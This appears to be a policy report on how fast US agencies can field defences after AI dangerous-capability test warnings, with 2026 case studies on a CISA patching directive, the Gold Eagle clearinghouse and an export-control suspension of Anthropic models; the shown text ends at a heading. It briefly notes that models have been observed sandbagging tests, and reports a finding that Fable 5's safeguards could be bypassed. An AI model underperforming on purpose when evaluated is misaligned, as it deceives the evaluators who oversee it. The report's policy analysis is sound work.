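# How Fast Governments Can Field Defences After an AI Warning: Rulemaking, Budgets and Procurement

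## From a test warning to a working defence: rules, budgets and contracts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies and governments run these tests on new models, often before release, and a bad result warns officials of a capability that most criminals and hostile states cannot yet use. How much the warning helps depends on fairly ordinary government processes. An agency needs legal power to compel anyone, money to buy anything and, for most equipment and much skilled labour, a contractor. Someone must then install the defence and make it work.

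Governments have little time after a warning because capabilities spread. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers discussed in May 2026, open-weight models trail the leading closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot effectively stop misuse afterwards. The estimate is rough because it comes from common benchmarks, and the theft of a closed model would shorten the gap. It still gives a rough idea of how long a government has between the first warning and the day when almost anyone can obtain the capability.

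### What a warning does and does not establish

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model is able to do even when it would normally refuse. Britain has its own AI Security Institute, and the larger developers also test their own models.

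An evaluation warning is a test result, published or shared privately, showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Officials could learn of a capability some weeks before the public does if developers give the government early access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The scheme is voluntary, but the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules.

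*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Testers see only performance. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into that network. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or allowed it too little computing time, or it may have underperformed because it was being tested, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on what a model could do, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. A government that has received no warning therefore cannot assume that the capability doesn't exist, and the capability may exist for some time before a warning arrives.

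When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model took over a simulated corporate network from start to finish. Nobody was defending that network, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the Institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that any such test result matters to the extent that the ability carries over to the tools, permissions and surroundings of a real attack. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch, as Epoch AI noted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. This is a fair objection to reading the April result as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the result itself, since safeguards, existing defences or the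 slowness of criminals would also explain a quiet few months.

A warning shows that a model can do something under stated conditions, but not who will try it, when, against whom or with what success. Officials must decide whether to act on that evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write, calls this the "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Models improve from month to month while major legislation usually takes years, which makes the dilemma harder to resolve.

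### The four steps

Some developers publish thresholds and promise specific safeguards if a model crosses one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states need an equivalent, and that they must know well before a model crosses a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. When they rated government readiness, they judged that in the great majority of cases a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared specifically. Governments looked somewhat better prepared for cyber and biological threats, because existing institutions could absorb part of the work. The evidence is thin, as the team acknowledges. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Their list of what a state needs is still sound,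 and it amounts to four steps: legal authority, money, a contract or a hire, and installation by whoever operates the system at risk.

**Legal authority.** A US agency can bind the public only under a power that Congress has given it. If no statute covers the matter, Congress must pass one. If a statute does, the agency normally uses notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The agency publishes a proposed rule, with its legal basis and terms, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the public comments. *Reg Map 2020* (2020), an official chart of the process, cites a presidential order that recommends a comment period of at least 60 days. The agency must then consider the comments and, according to guidance from the Office of the Federal Register, respond to them in the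 final rule. For significant rules, the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews both the proposed and final versions before they are published. A final rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is "major", the class with the largest economic effect.

Agencies can lawfully bypass most of this process. Under the good cause exception, an agency may skip prior notice and comment when they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately or soon after, and accepts comments afterwards. Congress can also allow this by statute, as it did for the pandemic loans to small businesses. GAO found that 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025 were interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal.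 A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten interim or direct final rules a year; in response to COVID-19 they issued 55. GAO did not examine whether each use was proper. The exception would be harder to apply to an AI warning, because the public-safety emergencies that agencies usually cite are under way when the agency acts, while a test result concerns a harm that has not happened. Courts have also tended to read the exception narrowly.

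An agency requests funds long before the year in which it will spend them. The White House budget office cuts and adjusts the request and includes it in the president's budget. Congress then writes its own appropriations, the laws that let agencies spend money for a stated purpose and period, and these may differ considerably from what the president sought. If Congress has not finished by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps funding at about last year's level and generally bars new programmes. A defence against a threat that nobody had heard of a year earlier would almost always count as a new programme. Officials who cannot wait may look for unspent money with a broad enough purpose, or Congress may pass a supplemental appropriation outside the annual cycle.

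**A contract or a hire.** Once officials expect funding, they write a requirement, which describes what the government needs. They publish it, companies bid, officials choose a winner, and the winner delivers. A losing bidder can protest, and a timely protest usually halts the work until it is resolved. For prototypes and quick purchases, some agencies can use an other transaction agreement, a form of contract exempt from most procurement regulations. To hire someone, an agency advertises the vacancy, selects a candidate and, for sensitive posts, waits for a security clearance.

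The government has the least control over installation, which means putting patches on machines, mounting sensors and training people to use them. Hospital technicians cannot always take systems offline when a federal agency wants them to, and a small water utility may have only one person who understands its computers, or none.

### Adding up the time

Two rules govern the total. When one step must wait for another, their times add. When steps can run side by side, the longest one governs. If an agency writes its rule while it seeks its money, and the contract and installation follow, the total is

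total = max(authority, money) + contract + installation

This example and its numbers are invented. Testers report that a new model can take over the pump controllers of small water utilities. The government decides to require a monitoring device at 500 utilities and to buy the devices for them. Writing the rule would take 8 months, obtaining the money 10, competitive bidding and delivery 5, and installation 6.

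| Arrangement (invented, in months) | Authority | Money | Contract | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the one before | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Rule and funding request start together | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| The same, with an interim final rule | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| The same, with money found in existing funds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

In the third row, an emergency power makes the rule seven months faster but doesn't shorten the total time, because the money would have arrived later than the rule even without the power. If the steps had run one after another, the power would have saved all seven months. An emergency power therefore saves only the time it removes from the longest chain of steps, so officials should find out which step is delaying the others before they use one.

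Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, while others wait only out of habit. An agency can draft its requirement and even invite bids before the money comes, but as a rule it may not commit funds that Congress has not appropriated. Installation has to wait for delivery, but devices arrive in batches, so the first utilities can start work while the factory is still making the rest. Adding up the stages therefore somewhat overstates the time for a large purchase. It understates the time if an official holds a warning for weeks, unsure whether it is their responsibility, because the count starts at the warning. For threats that did not come from an AI test, the count starts at the equivalent event, such as an attack that exposed a missing defence.

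### Who has to act

The steps do not all apply to every defence, and the main reason is who must do the work.

The quickest defences need only an order from the government to its own staff. Rules about agency management, personnel, public property and contracts are exempt from notice and comment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, can issue a binding operational directive requiring civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a given date. The agencies already have the staff, the machines and often the budget, so the remaining work is mostly installation.

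A directive of that sort does not apply to private companies, and private firms or local governments run most American critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Officials can advise these operators on the day of a warning. After its April tests, the AI Security Institute recommended regular security updates, access controls, sound configuration and comprehensive logging, all of which an organisation can start on without waiting for a law. But operators can decline, or agree and do nothing, and the advice comes with no money for a utility that lacks the staff. To compel them, a government needs a rule or an emergency power under an existing statute, and then inspectors or reports to learn whether they complied.

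Defences that need new equipment usually depend on all of the last three steps and on factories. Examples include detectors for airborne pathogens and the armoured vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq in 2007. Money alone does not shorten the time a production line needs, although earlier spending may have paid for a second line.

A defence counts as fielded only when it works in the hands of those who need it. Governments make announcements well before that, and each tends to mark the end of a single step, such as the president signing an order, Congress voting funds or an agency awarding a contract. All of these steps can be complete while no system is any safer. When the announcement is of a software patch, it can even increase the danger for a time, because attackers can compare the patched version with the old one to find the flaw, which makes every unpatched machine an easier target.

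In the fastest row of the water example, the government could announce a binding rule in month 1 and full funding in month 2. The devices would arrive in month 7 and the last utility would switch its device on in month 13. If an attacker obtained the capability from an open-weight model in month 6, well within the range that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives, none of the 500 utilities would have a working monitor yet.

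## The US response to Claude Mythos Preview, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. It was also the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts that month. Because the warning came from tests of an AI model, this case is a direct measure of how fast the US government responds to an AI warning.

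| Date (2026) | Days since 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model; the UK test result follows within the month |
| 21 April | 14 | Press reports that CISA has no access to the model |
| Early May | about 30 | Officials discuss shorter patch deadlines for federal agencies |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 10 June | 64 | CISA issues Binding Operational Directive 26-04 |
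| 2 July | 86 | The order's 30-day tasks fall due, including a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 14 July | 98 | The White House launches the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle |
| 1 August | 116 | The order's 60-day tasks fall due |
| 14 August | 129 | CISA describes Gold Eagle's tool for handling reports |
| 7 December | 244 | The directive's repair deadlines take effect for agencies, and matching rules for cloud suppliers |

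The earliest defence was private, because Anthropic's partners could look for flaws as soon as they had the model. They reportedly found 10,000 significant ones in a month of screening (TechTarget, *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*). CISA did not have this early access. It could still tell agencies to patch faster without knowing which flaws the model would find, and officials were discussing this by early May. The lack of access probably mattered more for advice about particular products, because CISA could not test the model itself on the software that hospitals and utilities run.

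Part of the eight weeks before the order seems to have been spent deciding how much to require of AI developers. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory. In May Trump declined to sign a draft that gave the government 90 days with a model before release, three times the period in the voluntary scheme he later signed. CISA could order federal agencies to fix their own machines without waiting for these decisions.

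### Directive 26-04, step by step

CISA needed no new rule because a statute cited in its *BOD 26-04* (2026) already provided the legal power to bind civilian agencies. It issued the directive eight days after the order, which suggests that its staff had been drafting it for some time. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the intelligence agencies operate.

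In the bulletin that announced the directive, CISA (2026) gave AI as a reason for acting: attackers who use it may need less time to exploit a flaw once a patch is out. The new scheme updates two earlier directives, one on internet-facing systems and one from 2021 on flaws that attackers are known to be using. An agency now asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
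- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the software (or disclose everything on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the questions about exploitation, automation and control for every catalogued flaw. Each agency must work out which of its own machines the public can reach. The four answers can combine in sixteen ways, and *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the deadline for each combination.

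| The flaw and the machine | In the known-exploited catalogue | Not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Public, automatable, total control | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days |
| Public, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Public, not automatable, total control | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Public, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not public, automatable, total control | 3 days and forensic check | 60 days |
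| Not public, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not public, not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not public, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

An agency has three days to fix a new flaw in its public mail server that no attacker has yet used, if the flaw would allow an automated attack and give the attacker total control. If the agency disconnects the server from the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. If attackers start using the flaw while the server is still public, and CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

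AI is most likely to change the answer to whether attackers can automate an attack. If better models let them automate every attack and nothing else changed, six of the eight deadlines would become shorter and the other two would stay the same. The deadline for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of a public machine would fall from 14 days to 3. Agencies would then have less time for each repair while AI tools were finding them more flaws to fix.

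According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance sets deadlines for the forensic check that run from the hour the agency adds a flaw to its catalogue. Staff should establish within 2 hours whether the shortest deadline applies, preserve evidence and patch within 24 hours, and finish a written report within 72. An organisation without a security team on call at night and at weekends could hardly meet these deadlines. Lawyers at Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They also noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has catalogued them. This gap is serious because an AI model that finds unknown flaws will lead to many cases of both kinds. Taking a machine off the internet would still help,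 but some public services cannot run offline.

The directive applies to contractors only if their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts and decide what to change. Agencies therefore have to amend contracts one by one before the deadlines apply to the companies that run many of their systems. CISA's acting director also urged all the agency's partners to adopt similar practices, while the Wiley Rein lawyers warned companies not to treat the federal schedule as one every organisation should follow.

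On 16 June FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, announced that its new rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026 instead of 1 June 2027. The grace period, which was to last until January 2028, now ends on 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. Most older certified services scan for flaws once a month, so a flaw could go unnoticed for ten times as long as the shortest deadline allows. FedRAMP could bring the date forward by almost six months because it had proposed the rules in August 2025, finished most of the drafting before Mythos Preview appeared, and tested a version with suppliers from February to May 2026.

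Agencies also had until 7 December to start repairing flaws on the new timetable. Of the 244 days between Anthropic's announcement and that date, 56 passed before the order, 8 more passed before the directive, and the remaining 180 were preparation time allowed by CISA. Some delay was unavoidable, because agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and needed time to identify every publicly reachable machine. Part of the scheme may have been working earlier. ComplianceHub (2026), a small compliance blog and so a weak source, reported that flaws in the catalogue in August already carried three-day and two-week deadlines.

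It is harder to tell whether agencies will meet the deadlines. Under the 2021 directive they had to report their progress on known exploited flaws, but SecurityWeek noted that CISA did not penalise those that were late. Under the new directive they must confirm their internet-facing addresses every quarter and give CISA their patching policies on request. Neither set of requirements produces a public record of how many flaws an agency fixed on time, and the full timetable began too late in 2026 to provide one that year.

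### The order's 30-day and 60-day tasks

The directive was one of several tasks in the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the others are harder to verify.

| Task | Lead | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security and Pentagon systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War | 2 July | No measure of success in the order |
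| Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems | CISA | 2 July | Met on 10 June, 22 days early |
| Ease access to security tools for states, local authorities and small operators | CISA | 2 July | Not shown |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Launched 14 July, 12 days late |
| Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office | 2 July | The order did not require a published answer |
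| Widen hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | The order set no number of hires |
| Build a classified test and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | National Security Agency (NSA), with others | 1 August | Framework reported complete; threshold not public |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to such models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Reported complete; contents not public |

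A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the NSA's director sets and applies. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials thus reported meeting the 1 August deadline, but outsiders cannot check the framework's threshold.

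Publishing the NSA's test methods would show hostile states what it can and cannot detect, and critics mostly accept this reason for secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agreed that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but noted that export-control rules have long published clear thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She also argued that the government had already been reviewing models informally, without published criteria, and cited a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both writes the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It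 proposed that federally funded research centres, which already hold the necessary clearances, carry out assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models.

The missing criteria affect defence directly, because a hospital that wants early access still cannot find out what would qualify it. Under the order, CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools by 2 July, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the NSA and its partners had until 1 August to decide which models were covered, so for a month CISA was required to ease access to a category of models that nobody had yet defined.

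### Gold Eagle

When AI tools report thousands of flaws, many of the reports are duplicates or wrong, and software maintainers cannot tell which flaws to fix first. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is supposed to collect the reports, check them, remove duplicates and pass the important ones to whoever can write a patch. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses Gold Eagle with support from CISA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and the administration said it was already operating on the day it launched.

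Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary, and it cannot order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch the administration had not said which agency would run it daily or how it would protect sensitive data. The software came a month later. It supplements an existing platform called VINCE, where researchers already report flaws and CISA will continue to handle each case, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A screening tool for an existing queue is a modest result for 129 days, though building on VINCE was probably the quickest way to get anything working.

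Officials defend the clearinghouse on grounds of volume and speed. CISA says AI now finds so many flaws that VINCE alone cannot cope, and that Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts without replacing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a way to protect banks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Some outside experts also saw value in it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that checked findings and routed fixes to everyone affected would bring "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thought the government was well placed to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Agencies know which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting, which software companies usually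 don't.

The same experts doubted much of the rest. Moussouris said that CERT/CC, which would receive the screened reports, does not have enough analysts for a programme this large, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also said that a single store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. Lorenc expected most researchers to keep reporting to the software's makers first. Alex Stamos, the security chief at an AI coding security firm, saw no need for the government to step in and argued that Congress had already given this work to CISA, before the administration cut the agency back. Several of these critics have a stake because they work for private security firms, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project. The complaint about analysts is still the most serious, because software can sort reports faster than people can negotiate a fix with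 each company affected.

Companies also have legal reasons not to share what they find. A bank that reports a weakness to Gold Eagle could give regulators or plaintiffs evidence against itself, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026). A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but when Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised the law's core protections only until 30 September 2026, as the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) pointed out. That was 78 days away, too soon for a bank's lawyers to rely on the protections. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* judged that success would depend on whether industry trusted the system enough to share its findings.

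Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start so that anyone could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. The useful measures would be the time from report to patch and from patch to installation, because the number of reports Gold Eagle receives would rise even if nobody fixed anything.

### What reached hospitals, banks and utilities

The order named small operators because they are the least able to protect themselves, but there is little evidence that they received any help. The administration did not name the infrastructure operators that joined Gold Eagle, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rural hospital or a local water utility was among them. Treasury's public statements suggested an early emphasis on financial institutions. The order also relied on existing funds, so in July the Congressional Research Service was unsure how CISA would pay for wider services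 to states and local authorities.

Even if every operator had received the tools, they would still have had to fix the flaws they found, and fixing was already slower than finding. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can use AI to write a working attack within minutes of learning about a new flaw, while the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches lagged behind such attacks by an average of seven days. During that week, even a perfectly run hospital can only disconnect the affected machine or watch it closely, and it must then test and install the patch. Some industrial equipment runs on custom software that its owner cannot patch at all. Many of these systems also contain open-source software, which often depends on volunteers who were struggling to keep up before the surge in reports.

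Old flaws show the same lack of capacity. The entries that ComplianceHub described in August included flaws first catalogued in 2015 and 2019. If attackers are still using those, some organisations have not installed patches that were available years before Mythos Preview existed. Aaron Mitchell, whose company HeroDevs helps others secure their software, told TechTarget that security and engineering teams could not keep up with the number of findings or the amount of change that constant upgrades require. In *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris's firm Luta Security judged from recent incidents that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws. Both companies sell help with the problem, and their opinions don't measure how many flaws any operator has fixed, but they are consistent with the catalogue entries. Access to a new model would not have fixed the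 shortage of technicians.

### The November breaches

In late November intruders reached the Treasury. Its financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some systems offline and extended filing deadlines, as Arghire (2026) reported in *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*. Attackers had also got into an FBI database of warrants and background checks and an open-source analysis system at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. In the same period Trump dismissed the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and replaced him with Kirsten Davies. The order had given the director's office a role in both the clearinghouse and the framework for new models.

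These breaches are weak evidence about Directive 26-04. The Treasury did not disclose how the intruders got in, and a stolen password would have worked however quickly agencies patched their systems. The news also broke about twelve days before the new repair deadlines took effect, and the directive exempts some intelligence systems. The FinCEN breach does show that, 232 days after the warning, the department in charge of Gold Eagle still had systems that an intruder could enter.

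The evidence for a more direct link to AI is weaker. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in 'cybersecurity incident'*, relaying the New York Times, reports that investigators believe the hackers in the CIA case may have used ARTEX, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer reportedly developed and released earlier in the year. The article does not show that ARTEX can do what Mythos Preview did in the British test. If the hackers did use it, attackers were using a freely or commercially released AI tool against a US intelligence system less than eight months after the April warning. The estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* implies that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027, and the directive's deadlines took effect near the middle of that range.

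The week after the Treasury breach, members of the House Financial Services Committee asked four financial regulators whether their own databases were safe, as FedScoop reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, said the office had recently hired a new chief information security officer and was looking critically at its public-facing portals. The chairman of the National Credit Union Administration pointed to a fiscal 2027 budget proposal that called for substantial further investment in cybersecurity.

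## Export-control letters: the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days after CISA gave civilian agencies until December to start repairing flaws faster, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service in a single evening. It used an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to trusted Project Glasswing partners.

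| Date (2026) | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | 3 | The letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 15 June | 6 | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 23 June | 14 | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | 17 | A second letter lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
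| 30 June | 21 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 22 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In general terms, officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The government already knew what the underlying technology could do, so its response time is measured from a report about the safeguards by researchers at Amazon. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter after the launch, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), so the government probably took three days at most to respond.

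The administration and Anthropic disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow technique exposing minor flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic and security experts who took its side, so it cannot settle the question.

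### How one letter replaced a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items that every exporter must check. An is-informed letter instead applies to one company and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* reports that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

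Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a person that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that it will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

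BIS did not need to write a new rule because its regulations already let it notify individual exporters. The 2018 Act also exempts Commerce's export-control work from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirement. Kessler told the committee that BIS did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

The second provision is a less secure legal basis. Its text expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required (GovInfo), but it applies to technology that the government has already identified under the same section, through a process that includes a notice and comment period. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis he had skipped it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the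 “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service to everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in California counts as a foreign person unless she is a permanent resident. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for violations.

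Many people also use a model without logging in to it, through sales software or coding tools that send prompts automatically on their behalf. Greenberg Traurig noted that the restriction could cover this indirect use of Fable 5, in which case Anthropic would also have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff. The letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but an individual licence suits a shipment to one known buyer much better than a service with hundreds of millions of users.

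Some observers doubted that the shutdown was a drafting accident. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two presidents, argued in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the administration's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Reddie (2026) suggested in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the company's decision to cut off every customer may also have served a political purpose. Neither offered direct evidence of motive, and the technical explanation is enough to account for the shutdown.

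### Whether access counts as an export

If the Canadian engineer asks Fable 5 to find a bug, a server receives her question and sends back an answer. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the server. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce's restriction on her therefore depends on whether giving her an answer releases the technology.

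Past practice suggests that export controls do not cover remote use of a model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on those opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill implies that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

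Commerce has two plausible replies. One is that a foreign laboratory with enough access could gain some of the model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a great many questions and training a rival model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

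The other reply concerns the answers themselves, which Rozenshtein says arguably meet the regulations' definition of technology when they contain the information needed to build or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking particular answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which is the factual point in dispute.

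Mayer Brown also questioned the suspension's geographical reach. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, and the firm found no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person in the world. It accepted, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing their use by hostile intelligence services. In support of the government, the export lawyer Loveless pointed out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

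### What review was open to the company

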